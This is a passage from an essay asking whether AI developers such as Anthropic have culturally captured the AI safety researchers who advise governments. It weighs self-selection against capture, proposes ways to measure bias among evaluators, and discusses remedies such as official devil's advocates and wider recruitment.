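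The clearest opposition comes from people who want development to stop. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at the protest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had drawn many of today's safety researchers into the field with his writings. In February, Soares and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders. For decades before that, their circle had treated persuading the public as a distraction.

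Developers can't have captured the whole community if the institute where it began campaigns against them. They could still have captured the part that governments consult most. The researchers who helped write scaling policies, the EU's Code and California's report mostly favoured rules that let development continue, and many had worked with developers. People who wanted a halt were less involved in that work. Cultural capture would produce this pattern, but so would self-selection and hiring, because someone who thinks a company should close is unlikely to apply for a job there or get one.

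### What evidence would separate the explanations

The most useful data would show researchers' views before and after they joined a developer, alongside the views of similar researchers who didn't join. Suppose that over two years, support for a legal limit on training fell from 60 to 40 per cent among those who joined and from 60 to 50 per cent among those who didn't. New evidence or a change in politics could explain ten points of the drop among those who joined, and the job would be the likely cause of the other ten.

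Those ten points might still come from salaries and shares instead of friendships. Comparing employees with embedded evaluators could help separate the two explanations, because the evaluators share an office with the developer's staff but aren't paid by the developer. Social contact would be the better explanation if the evaluators' views moved as far as the employees' did, while money would be the better explanation if only the employees' views moved.

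Nobody seems to have collected such data, but a few people have written enough for their views to be checked individually. Carlsmith supported restraint in AI development when he left Open Philanthropy, published an essay about it in March 2026 and linked to that essay when he signed the July letter. He therefore still stated this view after his first eight months at Anthropic. However, he is only one person, and an unusually public one, and his chief executive signed the same letter. Carlsmith had also discussed how a company might distort its employees' views, and he showed his farewell post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

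Kwak doubted that experiments on regulators were practical, but evaluators would be easier to study because much of their work is reading test results. Researchers could give several evaluators the same results, telling some that the model came from Anthropic and others that it came from a company they had no ties to. A consistent difference in their verdicts would be evidence of bias, because neither new arguments nor the model's behaviour could explain it.

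### Were the two groups ever separate?

Safety experts helped to start the AI industry, which complicates the idea of capture, because the term suggests that industry won over experts who were once independent of it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer, and some of OpenAI's staff left to create Anthropic as a more safety-focused rival. Amodei had debated the risks of AI with Yudkowsky before either company existed. If researchers at METR and Anthropic agree, they may have learned the same ideas from the same people, and the safety community may have influenced the companies.

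This is a strong objection to the word "capture". Carpenter and Moss require an industry to have caused the shift by its own action, and an industry can't have caused beliefs that predate it. Kwak accepts that what he calls cultural capture often falls short of their definition.

It is a much weaker defence of the researchers' independence. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the situation to oil. If people deeply worried about the climate had set up the three largest oil companies, he said, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong. Kwak himself includes a case where the ties came before the regulation. Federal inspectors of offshore oil rigs in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had nearly all worked for oil companies on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. The industry did not have to win them over, but the public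 still had few inspectors with any distance from it.

Advisers can lose their independence by growing close to an industry, or never have it because they and the founders came from the same circle. Either way, an official who asks them for a second opinion may hear the same view again. A ban on lobbying one's former agency, which Kwak would extend, or METR's refusal of employees' donations can protect existing independence. Where there was none to begin with, someone has to bring in people with other backgrounds. Kwak suggests recruiting regulators more widely, appointing official devil's advocates who must argue against the prevailing view, and giving outside groups full access to the regulatory process. Specialists from aviation, medicine or AI ethics could fill such posts, but they would know less about frontier models at first and would need time with them.
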